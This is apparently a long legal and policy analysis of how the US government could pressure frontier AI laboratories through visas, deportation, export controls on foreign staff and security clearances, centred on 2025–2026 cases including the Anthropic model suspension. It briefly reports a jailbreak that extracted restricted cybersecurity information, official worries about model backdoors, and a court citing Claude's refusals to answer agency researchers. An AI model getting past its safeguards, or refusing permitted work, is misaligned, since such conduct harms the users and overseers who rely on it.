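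In July 2026 the Second Circuit in New York ruled the same way in the case of Mohsen Mahdawi, another Columbia student, who had held a green card since 2015. Agents arrested him when he came for his citizenship interview. The judges did not decide whether the government had punished him for criticizing Israel. AP (2026) reports that he can raise that question in federal court after his immigration court proceedings end. The Daily Record's *Appeals court overturns order releasing pro-Palestinian advocate Mahdawi* (2026) quotes his lawyer objecting that the government could hold people "for months or even years on end" to censor them.

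By contrast, the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland, Virginia and the Carolinas, refused in July to let the government detain Badar Khan Suri again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Court denies Donald Trump admin. request to re-arrest pro-Palestinian student*. Khan Suri is an Indian scholar who came to Georgetown University on a postdoctoral fellowship in 2022. A district judge had released him after nearly two months in detention. The government took the case to the Supreme Court in September.

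A detained researcher's chance of a quick release depends on where her lawyers file her petition for release, unless the Supreme Court settles the matter. They normally have to file in the district where the government is holding her, and ICE can move her to another district within hours. When agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University near Boston, they drove her through New Hampshire to Vermont that night and flew her to Louisiana the next morning. Her petition stayed in New England only because her lawyers had filed it before the flight.

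### What happens in the immigration courts

Öztürk had co-written an article in the Tufts student newspaper criticizing the university's response to the war in Gaza. The State Department revoked her visa, and the article was the only reason the authorities gave, according to Reuters' *Pro-Palestinian Tufts University graduate targeted by Trump administration returns to Turkey*. She spent 45 days in detention.

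Officials publicly accused Öztürk of supporting Hamas, but the State Department acknowledged in internal documents that there was no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organization. The Independent's *Case dropped against Tufts student who was grabbed off the street* reports that officials had relied on an online directory of student activists compiled by a pro-Israel group. A senior diplomat repeatedly warned Rubio that revoking visas and green cards over protected speech would probably fail in court.

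An immigration judge ended Öztürk's deportation case in January 2026, ruling that the government had not shown a basis for it. The government appealed, and in April it fired the judge. A week later Öztürk's lawyers announced a settlement. Vermont Public's *Rümeysa Öztürk settles with US government and returns to Turkey* (2026) reports that a government lawyer had acknowledged in a letter dated March 30 that she had been in lawful status throughout her time in the country. Öztürk had finished her doctorate by the time of the settlement and went home to Turkey. DHS said it was "glad to see Ozturk self-deported" and called student visas "a privilege, not a right".

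She won almost everything she could have sought, but a settlement sets no precedent for other cases. A laboratory whose researcher won similar terms would still have been without her for six weeks, and possibly permanently.

Khan Suri has done worse in the immigration courts, where a judge ruled on November 28, 2026, that the government could deport him. The judge relied on a letter in which Rubio wrote that Khan Suri threatened US foreign policy. Khan Suri has until December 28 to appeal to the Board, according to Truthout's *Immigration Judge Rules Trump Can Deport Scholar Badar Khan Suri*. DHS had accused him of spreading Hamas propaganda. Khan Suri says agents told him he had lost his visa over social-media posts. He says his only offences were supporting the Palestinian cause and marrying an American of Palestinian origin. An immigration judge cannot strike down the foreign-policy ground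 for deportation as unconstitutional, so his main argument has to wait for a federal court.

In Khalil's case the government added a charge that was on its face unrelated to foreign policy, alleging that he had left information off his green-card application. An immigration judge ordered him deported on that charge in September 2025, and the Board rejected his appeal in April 2026. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia, argues in a brief to the Fifth Circuit that the charge was another attempt to punish his speech. A researcher with a green card faces the same danger, because even if the First Amendment protects everything she has said about AI policy, it will not protect her from a charge based on a real omission on an old form.

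### The student records of spring 2025

Some of the youngest people at AI laboratories are graduates working on OPT, the work permission that follows a student visa. They still have a record in SEVIS, the federal database of foreign students, and if the government terminates that record, they cannot lawfully work.

In March and April 2025, ICE terminated the immigration records of thousands of students. Officials had run about 1.3 million names through a law-enforcement database and found about 6,400 matches, many of them for minor incidents or dropped charges. Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in dozens of cases ordered the government to restore the records, often within days. On April 25, the government told the courts it would restore them.

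These students did much better in court than Khalil because they argued that ICE had broken the ordinary rules for ending a record, a claim Congress had not barred courts from hearing. They were not asking a court to stop a deportation case or undo a visa revocation. Even so, a graduate at an AI laboratory would have had to stop work during the weeks without a record.

The database search suggests that the terminations were indiscriminate rather than political. But Higher Ed Dive's *Trump admin reignites court battle over student deportations based on speech* cites a recent paper that found a strong correlation between pro-Palestinian protests at a college in spring 2024 and later terminations there. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that officials were targeting political expression. The correlation is better evidence about the overall pattern than about why any one student's record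 was terminated, and a police match and a protest could both have played a part.

### Lawsuits against whole policies

Courts rarely review individual visa revocations, so several groups have challenged the policies behind them. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued over what they called a policy of ideological deportation. After a trial in Boston, Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as citizens, and that officials had violated those rights by targeting pro-Palestinian students and academics. In January 2026 he set the policy aside and gave members of the two associations extra protection against retaliation.

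Both sides appealed. In August, the academic groups told the First Circuit that they needed an injunction to stop the government from enforcing the policy (Eakin, 2026, *1st Circ. Asked To Stop Student Removals For Palestine Speech*). The government filed its latest brief on October 29 (Knight Institute, 2026, *Government's Response and Reply*). A foreign researcher at OpenAI can cite Young's reasoning, but she will have the extra protection only if she belongs to one of the associations.

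A second ruling came from northern California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Stanford University's student newspaper sued after foreign students turned down stories, asked it to remove old articles or left the paper for fear of losing their immigration status. In August 2026 Judge Noël Wise ruled that the government could not revoke students' visas or deport them for protected speech (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). She found that officials had gone beyond speech about the war in Gaza and also targeted people who criticized the right-wing commentator Charlie Kirk after his killing. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit in October.

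Wise's finding gives AI researchers less reason to believe that these powers are only for disputes about the Middle East. However, her ruling does not establish whether a detained researcher could get out quickly, and the Ninth Circuit may reverse it.

### People who study and moderate platforms

The nearest precedent for AI laboratories is a visa policy that the State Department announced in May 2025. Under it, consular officers were to look closely at applicants whose work on social media the administration regards as censorship of Americans. In December the department told consulates to check the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of H-1B applicants for work in content moderation, fact-checking, compliance or online safety. Frontier laboratories employ people in several of these fields.

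That month the government also extended the policy to green-card holders. The State Department said Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was among those it wanted to keep out. Ahmed already lived in the United States on a green card, and his wife and child are American. He sued before anyone arrested him, and two days after the announcement a New York judge temporarily barred the government from arresting him. A researcher who gets some warning may therefore be better off suing immediately than waiting to see whether they are arrested.

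The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR), an association of academics, journalists and civil-society groups, sued in March 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *CITR v Rubio 2026.07.14 OPINION ON PI MOTION* (2026), the coalition alleges that the policy grew into a broader campaign against noncitizens who work on misinformation, compliance, and trust and safety. Some researchers had dropped or narrowed projects, and others had stopped speaking publicly. Chief Judge James Boasberg found that this had harmed the coalition itself, so it could sue without waiting for the government to deport a member.

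The government argued that it was protecting Americans from foreign officials who try to censor them. Boasberg accepted that it might have a legitimate interest in keeping such officials out. But the policy also covered academics and fact-checkers, and only those who favored content moderation, so he found that it probably discriminated by viewpoint. He suspended the policy in July while the case continues. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026) gives the fullest account and calls the ruling an initial victory. Tagliasacchi and Snyder used to work at the Knight Institute, which represents the coalition.

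Boasberg's reasoning would apply almost unchanged to a policy of refusing visas to foreigners who want stricter regulation of AI. It would be much less help to a single researcher whose visa the State Department revoked without an announcement. Her lawyers would first have to show that a policy existed, and the officials who could confirm it would have strong reasons not to.

### The First Amendment and *Reno v. AADC*

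The Supreme Court said in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech. But in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), it allowed the government to deport former members of the Communist Party, including people who had left the party before Congress passed the law used to deport them. The Court has given radical speech much more protection since then, but it has never overruled *Harisiades*.

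The government's strongest modern precedent is *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), usually called *AADC*. In 1987 the immigration service tried to deport seven Palestinians and a Kenyan living in Los Angeles, who it said supported the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. It first charged them with advocating communism, then dropped that charge and charged the six who had temporary visas with routine violations, such as overstaying. An official told the press that the change was tactical and that the service still wanted to deport them because of their links to the Popular Front.

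The Supreme Court held that 8 U.S.C. 1252(g) barred their lawsuit claiming they had been singled out. Justice Antonin Scalia added that someone who is "unlawfully in this country" generally has no constitutional right to fight deportation by arguing that the government chose him for his views. He wrote that such arguments would delay deportations and might force the government to disclose its foreign-policy reasons or its intelligence. He also did not think it a great injustice to hold someone to the terms on which he had entered. He allowed that some discrimination might be outrageous enough to justify an exception, but he did not give an example.

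A foreign researcher who criticizes AI policy is therefore much safer if she has complied with immigration rules. For instance, foreigners in the United States must report a change of address within ten days, and a wilful failure to do so can make them deportable. *AADC* suggests that officials may pursue her for breaking such a rule even if their real objection is to her testimony to Congress.

*AADC* is harder to apply to someone like Öztürk, who had broken no rule. She became deportable because the government revoked her visa over an article. If that were enough to defeat a free-speech claim, officials could create grounds for deportation whenever they disliked what someone had said. The government can answer that Congress gave the Secretary this discretion and deliberately barred most judges from reviewing it. *AADC* is probably better read as not covering her, since Scalia was writing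 about people who were in the country unlawfully, but the Second and Third Circuits sent Mahdawi and Khalil back to the immigration process without deciding the question.

As for the eight people in Los Angeles, an immigration judge threw out the last two cases in 2007, twenty years after the arrests.

### A physicist and a rocket engineer

The United States has used these powers against leading scientists before. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and helped persuade President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously. By autumn 1942 he was working under the physicist Arthur Compton in Chicago on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. He argued constantly with its new military head, General Leslie Groves.

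In October Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to sign it, and he refused (William Lanouette, *Genius in the Shadows*, 1992). Compton had also considered sending Szilard away but decided to keep him in Chicago. Groves had agents follow Szilard for months and ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". Szilard became an American citizen in March 1943, so he could no longer be interned as an enemy alien.

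No court was involved. Szilard kept his freedom because one senior official would not sign a letter, and today's foreign-policy ground for deportation also depends on a single official's signature. Groves may have sincerely thought Szilard was a security risk, but he also wanted to get rid of a difficult colleague, and the draft letter would have served either purpose.

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and worked on secret military projects during World War II. In 1950 the authorities revoked his security clearance, accusing him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the late 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, customs officers seized his papers and immigration agents detained him for about two weeks.

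In April 1951 immigration officials ordered his deportation as a former Communist, but other officials thought he knew too much to be allowed into Communist China. For more than four years he could neither settle in the United States nor leave it, and for much of that time he needed permission to travel outside Los Angeles County. The California Institute of Technology kept him on the faculty, and its president lobbied for him in Washington without much effect.

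The United States let Qian leave in August 1955, during talks with China about prisoners and other detained citizens, just after China had released eleven American airmen. He went on to lead China's missile programme, which tested a nuclear-armed missile in 1966. Dan Kimball, a former Under Secretary of the Navy, later called Qian's expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Iris Chang, in *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), found no evidence that Qian had been a spy and argues that he had intended to stay in America.

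Qian brought experience of organizing large research projects that few people in China had, though China would surely have built missiles eventually without him, and it had a good deal of Soviet help until 1960. His case illustrates the risk of threatening scientists with deportation. The threat can frighten them, but a government that carries it out gives their abilities to another country and loses its leverage over them.

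### What Anthropic told its investors

The most direct evidence that an AI company fears this kind of pressure is Anthropic's warning about "targeted immigration or visa actions" in its October 2026 prospectus. The company said particular government bodies might also single it out for investigations, enforcement or licensing restrictions.

Anthropic also wrote that its positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". It did not name President Trump, who had attacked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a social-media post the month before. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company expects to continue its political advocacy, so the fear of retaliation had not, at least publicly, changed its behavior.

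Companies that sell shares have good reason to disclose even unlikely risks, because investors may sue over any they leave out. Anthropic's warning therefore shows that the company considered visa retaliation possible, but gives little indication of how likely it thought retaliation was. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) points out that Anthropic also did not say how many employees might be affected.

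As of early December 2026, there was no public record of the government revoking a visa, detaining anyone or starting a deportation case to pressure a frontier laboratory. This is only moderately reassuring, because visa records are confidential and a researcher who wants her visa back may avoid talking to journalists.

The best-known immigration case at a frontier AI laboratory appears to have been a routine denial. In April 2025 Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had lived in the United States for 12 years, learned that USCIS had refused her a green card, and she planned to work from Vancouver. OpenAI said that the application dated from before she joined the company and that there might have been a problem with the paperwork. Nobody produced evidence that her job at OpenAI influenced the decision.

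The student cases also differ from leverage. The government punished Öztürk without offering to restore her visa if Tufts changed its policy on Israel, and any effect on the university came from other people's fear of the same treatment. To use these powers as leverage over Anthropic, an official would have to let the company know, however indirectly, what would end the punishment.

Anthropic could challenge such a threat under *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce others into punishing or suppressing speech. The company could argue that threatening its employees to silence it is the same kind of abuse, and it could sue in its own name so that a frightened employee would not have to. But it would need proof of the threat, and officials could deny any connection.

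### The four tests

| Official act | Which key staff it reaches | How fast it acts | Can it single out one person? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking a visa while the holder is abroad | Temporary visa holders who travel | At once | Yes | Almost never |
| Revoking a visa inside the United States | Temporary visa holders | Arrest within days, deportation after months or years | Yes | Mainly in the deportation case |
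| Ending a student record | Recent graduates on OPT | At once | Yes | Yes, and within days in 2025 |
| Using the foreign-policy ground | Anyone who is not a citizen, including green-card holders | Arrest within days, deportation after months or years | Yes | Usually only after the immigration courts have ruled |
| Detention | Anyone facing deportation | At once | Yes | Quickly in some regions, but not in others |
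| Denaturalization | Naturalized citizens with a flaw in their application | Over years | Yes | Yes, because the government has to sue first |

The government can use any of these powers against a single person, and the foreign-policy ground also applies to senior researchers who got their green cards years ago and have little to fear from the H-1B system. Arresting one of them would be hard to keep quiet, though, and the laboratory could pay for excellent lawyers. An official who wanted to avoid a fight would do better to wait until a researcher on a temporary visa went abroad and then revoke the visa. A worried laboratory can advise its foreign staff not to travel abroad, but those who follow the advice give up foreign travel even if the government never acts.

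## Barring foreign staff from the models they build

The US government can treat showing a model to a foreign researcher as exporting it, which can leave her unable to do her work even if she keeps her visa and her job. Foreign employees at Anthropic lost access to the company's two newest models this way in June 2026.

### Exports inside the United States

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology and source code as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Letting someone read controlled code on a screen or explaining controlled technology in a meeting can count as a release. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a researcher who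 grew up in Beijing and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

The rules exempt citizens, green-card holders and protected persons such as refugees, so "foreign person" is a narrower term than "foreign national". An Indian engineer with a green card may see whatever her American colleagues see. Engineers born in India wait longest for green cards, so they spend the most years subject to export controls.

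Just Security expects that most laboratory employees will never need controlled information. There are exceptions, partly because a model's answers can be controlled technology. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon might receive controlled information if the model succeeds.

When a company petitions for an H-1B or O-1 worker, it must state whether it needs an export licence for the technology she will see. If so, it must keep the technology from her until it gets the licence. USCIS can therefore approve her petition while BIS is still deciding whether she may have access to the technology the job involves.

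Each licence application covers one person. The company describes the technology and the job and attaches the person's résumé, which officials check for signs that she might pass the technology on. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review the application. Officials can attach conditions to a licence, such as logging everything she opens. Under a 1995 executive order, they should settle a case or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for more information. She cannot do the controlled work until they decide, and three months is a long wait at a company that releases several models a year.

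Chinese citizens face the tightest restrictions. Exceptions let companies release some technology to citizens of partner countries without applying for a licence, but no comparable exception covers China. Under separate rules for military technology, the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that laboratories may have to exclude Chinese staff from some weapons-related tests, though not from models in general.

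### A licence requirement for one company

BIS usually imposes controls by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can also write privately to one company to require a licence for something the published rules allow without one. The Commerce Department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department does not publish the letters, but a public rule often follows.

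A letter is also quicker to produce than a licence decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the other departments do not have to approve such letters. S&P Global (2026) reports that none of them formally reviewed the June letter to Anthropic.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds in that letter. The first was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the second ground, given what the models could reportedly do in cyberattacks. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using either ground to require a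 licence for every foreign person worldwide.

It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as receiving an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS cannot already do so. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stay on American servers while foreign customers use it.

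These objections are much stronger for customer access than for staff access. A customer in Toronto gets answers from the model, but a foreign researcher at Anthropic may read the training code or handle the weights. If BIS controlled the code or the weights, barring her from them would be a fairly ordinary use of the deemed-export rule. The government could therefore lose in court over customer access and still keep foreign staff from much of their work.

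### From the letter to the shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days before the letter arrived. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against uses such as finding flaws in other people's software. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of organizations.

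The dispute began with a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had used prompts to get restricted cybersecurity information from Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted the Treasury Secretary.

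David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such evaluations.

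Anthropic gives a very different account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm, read Amazon's paper and said it did not describe a jailbreak. Officials may still have seen something worse, but the government has not shown publicly that they had.

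The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary but threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Wilful violations of the export statute carry up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would have tested the letter's legality by ignoring it.

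Anthropic said the order covered "any foreign national", including its own employees. It could not screen its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

### Who was locked out

Journalists soon began naming the scientists who could no longer use their own company's models. IBTimes UK wrote in its headline that Anthropic's top AI scientist was locked out because he was not American, but reported in the article that he had a green card, which exempted him. Anthropic declined to confirm details about individual employees.

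A list compiled from birthplaces will include many exempt people, and even a correct list of citizenships would not show who has a green card. The press and Anthropic also wrote of "foreign nationals" rather than "foreign persons". A cautious company with 90 minutes to comply might have locked out some people the law did not require it to exclude.

The exclusion would still have applied to a British researcher on an O-1 visa who had spent a year training Mythos 5. Her visa would have remained valid and Anthropic could have kept paying her, but the company would have needed a licence before giving her access to the model. It could have moved her to other work in the meantime. If she had been on an H-1B and the new job was materially different, Anthropic might also have had to file an amended petition with USCIS.

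### The negotiation

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Set to Meet Trump Officials Over AI Security Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic executives planned to meet officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. That day's talks ended with the controls still in place, according to a Wired report cited in The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

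On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 remained, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards.

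Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, explicitly including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The foreign staff had been barred from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days.

The government got commitments from Anthropic in return. Lutnick wrote in the second letter that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. In a later letter seen by Reuters, he said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to DW. These commitments fit the government's account that the two sides worked together to solve a security problem. They also show that the restrictions gave the government bargaining power, since customers could not use Anthropic's best models while the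 talks continued.

It is much less clear that the lockout of staff added to that pressure. Anthropic would have had almost as strong a reason to negotiate if the letter had exempted its employees, because the shutdown affected hundreds of millions of users. Lutnick also readmitted the staff before the general public, which would have been odd if he had been using them to pressure the company.

### An earlier plan to bar foreign staff

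The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models. According to Just Security's summary, industry objections kept the idea out of the president's executive order on AI in early June. The order instead set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government new models before release. A few days later the president told security agencies to help companies with personnel vetting, which would let more foreign staff keep their access.

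No official has publicly confirmed The Information's account, and it does not establish that the letter to Anthropic was a second attempt at the same plan. The letter may have covered staff simply because deemed exports are a standard part of export licensing, and anyone drafting a letter about all exports of a model would probably include them. But the companies now know that officials have considered a general ban and can impose a similar one on a single laboratory within hours. Kessler told the House committee that companies that do not follow the voluntary process know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

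### The Pentagon's argument about Chinese staff

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had already used the nationality of Anthropic's employees as an argument against the company in March 2026. In the underlying contract dispute, the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to permit their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

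The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he signed on March 3. Anthropic sued on March 9.

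Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, defended the designation in a declaration to the court on March 17. He called Anthropic's employment of Chinese nationals a security risk because China's National Intelligence Law could require them to help its intelligence services. He acknowledged that other American labs carried a similar risk but said their conduct towards the department reduced it.

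The security concern is real. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. An official could also reasonably worry more about the same employees if their company had weaker controls or was less willing to cooperate.

But Michael's argument requires Anthropic's controls to differ from its competitors' in some relevant way, and the record suggests they don't. The department's own counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The agency may not have checked every employee, but it would be surprising if it had overlooked where a leading AI company recruits. Judge Rita Lin found that the record contained no discussion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk from before the contract dispute became public.

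Michael had also made the case for the designation in a four-page memo on March 2. According to the court's summary, he worried about hidden backdoors, Anthropic altering its models during a war, and the company's hostility in the press. The summary includes no concern about foreign staff. Two days later, he emailed Amodei a revised contract, writing "we are very close here". If he was ready to sign a contract that would have left Anthropic's Chinese engineers in their jobs, it is hard to believe he thought they were an intolerable danger.

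The designation was also a poor remedy for the problem Michael described. If the department was worried about who had worked on Claude, it could have asked Anthropic to limit who handled the versions for national-security users. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model would not remove the risk, because Michael himself said the competitors had similar staff. He distinguished the companies by how they had behaved towards the department, and Lin likewise concluded that "trust" was the only factor left in the government's case that was unique to Anthropic.

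The March declaration therefore seems to state a real concern, which the department used to support a decision it had already made for other reasons. The June letter is harder to judge. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Several officials had publicly attacked the company, and the government had not restricted other models that Anthropic said could do the same things.

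On the other hand, a large investor in Anthropic had raised the alarm, and the company had originally called its Mythos technology too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic was also not the only laboratory under pressure, since OpenAI limited the release of new models that month at the government's request. A security judgement probably did more to prompt the June letter than the quarrel with the Pentagon, though the quarrel may well have made officials less patient. Neither explanation gives a good reason to include the staff, since an employee who can already use the version with fewer safeguards does not need a jailbreak.

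### Where the lawsuits stand

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and federal courts have ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. On August 27 Lin ruled that the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 was unlawful. That statute concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found that the government had no basis for treating Anthropic as one. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Her permanent injunction against that designation was still in force after the D.C. Circuit upheld the other one, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

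The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person" and, in the majority's view, does not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Both points concern how the model and the company behaved, rather than who works there. The majority also concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy.

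Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Meanwhile the Defense Department can keep excluding Anthropic's products from its contracts under the second statute.

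Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, filed a separate lawsuit over the June letter, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. The department withdrew the controls within weeks, so it can argue that there is nothing left for a court to decide. A company that receives a similar letter could face the same problem if it gets its models back before a judge rules on whether the government could take them away.

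### The proposal for the national laboratories

In January 2026 a group of senators asked the Energy Department to exclude Chinese nationals from the national laboratories it oversees. Since April 2025, Congress has required citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to get a waiver from the Energy Secretary before entering the non-public areas of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The senators' request was not binding, and no general ban appears to have followed.

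Such a ban would affect few people at frontier companies, mainly those who work with the national laboratories on joint projects or safety tests. But depending on how officials wrote it, it could cover more of those people than export law does, because a rule about Chinese citizens would include green card holders unless it exempted them.

### What a laboratory may do by itself

Officials might prefer companies to exclude foreign staff without a formal order, but companies that did so would risk breaking US employment law. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, employers generally may not dismiss or refuse to hire US citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most green-card holders because of their citizenship status. A laboratory that reserved jobs on its best model for US citizens would therefore probably break the law, unless a statute, regulation, executive order or government contract required it. The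 export rules also use section 1324b to define protected persons.

The Justice Department has pursued companies for applying export rules too strictly. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from green-card holders as part of its export checks. The same year the department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs by wrongly claiming that export law barred it from hiring them. SpaceX denied the claim, and the Trump administration dropped the case in 2025. A laboratory's risk of being sued for excluding too many people may therefore depend on which administration is in office.

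A researcher on an H-1B does not have this protection against citizenship discrimination. She can still sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act if her employer discriminates by national origin, and a policy against Chinese nationals would expose the employer to that claim. Title VII has an exception for jobs subject to national-security requirements under a statute or executive order, but a private request from an official would not normally qualify.

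A formal licence requirement can make it lawful for a company to bar foreign staff from a model. Anthropic could lawfully keep foreign persons away from Mythos 5 in June because the government had ordered it to get a licence before giving them access. An official who wants a laboratory to exclude its Chinese staff will therefore usually have to put the demand in writing, which the company's lawyers can then challenge.

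### The four tests

| Official act | Which key staff it reaches | How fast it acts | Can it single out one person? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring one company to get a licence for a model | All its foreign persons, but not green-card holders | Within hours in June 2026 | No, it applies to the company, though officials can exempt groups | Only on limited grounds, and the government can withdraw the letter first |
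| Delaying or refusing one employee's licence | Foreign persons who need controlled technology, above all Chinese citizens | At once, because the employee has to wait for approval | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Citing foreign staff in a supply-chain designation | No one directly, but the company has a reason to move or dismiss them | Over weeks or months | No | Yes, and two courts have disagreed |
| Barring a nationality from the national laboratories | The few who work there on joint projects | As soon as officials enforce it | Yes, if officials decide on waivers | Uncertain |

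Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export statute from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but it usually cannot ask a judge to decide whether the officials weighed the evidence sensibly.

The individual licence is the best suited of these measures to quiet bargaining. BIS normally keeps applications confidential, and officials have broad discretion over how much risk to accept. They could approve one Chinese researcher, delay another and attach conditions to a third without having to explain publicly why. For now, this would give them leverage over only a few AI researchers, because most work at frontier laboratories needs no licence. If the government placed lasting controls on model weights or training code, the companies would need individual approval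 for many more of their staff.

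## How security clearances are granted, withheld and revoked

A security clearance is the US government's decision that a person may have access to classified information. The government can take clearances away, which gives it leverage over US-born engineers who work with secrets, whom it can't pressure through visas or export licences. Clearances matter mostly to citizens because foreigners can almost never get one.

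### From sponsorship to appeal

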